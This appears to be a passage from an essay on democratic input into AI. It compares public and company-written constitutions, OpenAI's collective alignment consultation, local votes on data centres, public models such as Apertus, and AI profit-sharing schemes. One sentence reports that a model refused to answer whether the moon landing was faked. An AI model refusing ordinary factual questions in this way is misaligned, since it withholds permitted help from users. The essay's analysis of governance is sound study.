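Both statements are equally popular overall, but the second fails because more than a third of the smaller group doesn't support it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that the public constitution is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication gives some protection to a large group that votes differently from the rest, but much less to, say, blind people, who would be a small part of both groups.

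The researchers also chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, which produced the 75 principles that Anthropic (2023) published beside its own. For example, a statement that AI should be respectful became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

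In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and these choices guide the training. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, so any systematic difference between the models must come from the principles.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and more of its principles described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who used both found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, and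 the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

The models also handled controversy differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public model more often declined to give political opinions, in keeping with the public's request for an impartial chatbot. As a result, its answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning.

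This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. They also didn't ask participants which principle the model should put first when two conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and left these trade-offs to the model. This matters because most people favour both principles, and the difficult decisions are about choosing between them.

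Anthropic and its partner also kept control at every stage. They wrote the first rules, decided which statements were relevant and chose the cut-off. Anthropic wasn't bound to use the resulting model in its products. In March 2024 it added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, but it chose the other principles itself.

### OpenAI's collective alignment work

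OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more international consultation on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests that OpenAI had selected, and explained their choices, rather than commenting on the Spec itself.

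OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the 80% agreement may partly reflect that training rather than the Spec.

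The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a person and others by an AI model. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers also considered matters that participants hadn't seen, such as whether a more permissive rule could help someone manipulate large numbers of people. Such risks are a sensible reason not to follow individual preferences automatically. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it was least likely to accept changes to the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. The consultation changed the Spec's wording but, unlike Anthropic's experiment, it doesn't show how much public input altered a model.

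In January 2026 OpenAI published the participants' reasons as well as their rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests. Some contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context. A shorter version of the data set resolves such conflicts by keeping up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

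The scoring method for the full data set also favours criteria that OpenAI prepared over those that participants wrote. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Several people could rate a prepared criterion, but only the participant who wrote a new one rated it. If the average ratings are equal, a prepared criterion with 16 ratings counts twice as much as a participant's.

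In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking better, at about 75%. A company can therefore learn what a group wants on average and still be wrong about what many people in that group want.

*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* warns that projects of this kind are too close to companies and could lead to public spending on private market research. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for their own consultations, but the comparison with market research is fair because the participants had no power to make the companies do anything they didn't want to do. Larger samples wouldn't change this. A random sample of 1,000 people already measures public opinion to within about three percentage points, so asking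 a million would mostly add precision.

### Local votes on data centres

American voters used that kind of power in November 2026. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states. Voters supported restrictions or opposed data centres in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected additional reviews for industrial projects.

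Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned all data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that ten Ohio cities and villages wrote restrictions into their charters, the basic laws of a local government.

Some measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory, but companies can't disregard the result of a binding one. In Monterey Park, California, voters approved a permanent ban on data centers by 10,321 to 1,362, and only another public vote can reverse it (Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

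Even a binding vote can come too late to affect a project that has already been approved. In April 2026, the Wisconsin city of Port Washington held the country's first anti-data-center referendum, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). According to Ballotpedia, residents proposed it after the city council approved a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle that would need about 3.5 gigawatts, or 140 times Ohio's 25-megawatt limit. The measure passed by about two to one, but it restricts only future projects, and business groups have challenged it in court.

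These votes also let residents decide only whether a company may put a large building in their town, not what the models inside it will refuse to do, who may use them or where the profits go. Many voters had other concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger about utility bills and pollution. A rejected company can usually look for another town. If enough towns refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive, which could help companies that already have data centres, because new competitors would have trouble building their own.

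### Public computers and public models

Governments can also provide AI themselves. Seger and colleagues list access to computing power, such as grants of time on a large computer, as one way to let more people develop AI. They warn that this access can also help people build harmful systems, so somebody has to assess the risks before granting it.

The United States began a pilot of such a scheme, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024. It gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models from public bodies and companies. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the full programme over six years. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend that much on compute in less than a month. The programme could make a great difference to a university laboratory that otherwise has only a few chips, but it couldn't support a competitor to Claude.

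Switzerland has used a public computer to build a model. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model whose larger version has 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so Apertus is much more open than gpt-oss or Large 4.

Apertus is also evidence about whether companies' private data keep others out. Its developers had no large consumer service to draw data from, but they trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text, which is in the same size range as the text Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5. The difference in computing power is far greater. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer they used, has slightly more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly comparable to an H100, and shares them among many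 scientific projects. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is about 160 times as many.

A public model can reduce dependence on private developers for some purposes. A Swiss hospital or court can inspect Apertus and run it without a company's permission, and its developers answer to public institutions instead of shareholders. But citizens don't vote on how the model behaves. Public ownership gives them influence only through the government and the universities, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends. It gives them no influence over ChatGPT or Claude, which far more people use.

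### Sharing the profits

Sharing AI profits more widely could help people who never use AI or who lose their jobs to it. Seger and colleagues add that generative AI makes money from text and art that people produced over centuries, so sharing the profits would partly compensate them.

Under the Windfall Clause, a company that promised half of its yearly profits above $1 trillion would owe $100 billion on a profit of $1.2 trillion and nothing on a profit of $900 billion. Because the threshold is so high, signing costs a company little, but nobody has received any money so far.

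Companies can also change their promises before they have to pay anything, as OpenAI did when it removed the cap on its investors' returns in 2025. A contract that outsiders can enforce in court would be more reliable, but even then the company would share only its money and would still make all the decisions about its models.

Governments could instead collect the money through taxes or a public wealth fund, which owns investments on behalf of citizens. Alaska's fund, built on oil revenue, pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) mentions public wealth funds and "tax modernization" among the ideas the company wants to work on with policymakers, but doesn't propose a tax rate, a fund size or any payments. The same passage presents free access to ChatGPT as a way for everyone to take part in the AI economy, though free access widens the use of AI without sharing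 its profits. Anthropic's economic policy framework similarly aims to share the benefits of AI broadly.

If a public fund owned the OpenAI foundation's $130 billion stake in the company and paid out 4% of its value each year, it would distribute $5.2 billion. That is about $15 a year for each American, or 65 cents for each person in the world. The payments would matter only if AI companies grew to many times their 2025 value, which is also when people might need them most.

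Some money has already gone to charities. In an early round of grants in December 2025, OpenAI's foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 American non-profits, or about 12 cents per American. These grants can matter a lot to the recipients, but they are donations, and the foundation chooses who gets them. No AI company yet pays the public a regular dividend.

A public fund could give citizens some control as well as income if its shares carried votes. With 10% of the votes, it could question the directors and support other shareholders' proposals, but it couldn't decide when the company releases a model. A fund with a majority could, but its managers would then have great power, and citizens would need a way to hold them to account. A tax raises money without giving the public votes, but a company can't cancel it as it can a promise. Both a tax and a fund would give the government a financial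 interest in AI companies' success. If millions of voters expected a yearly dividend from AI, politicians might be more reluctant to pass safety rules that would reduce it.
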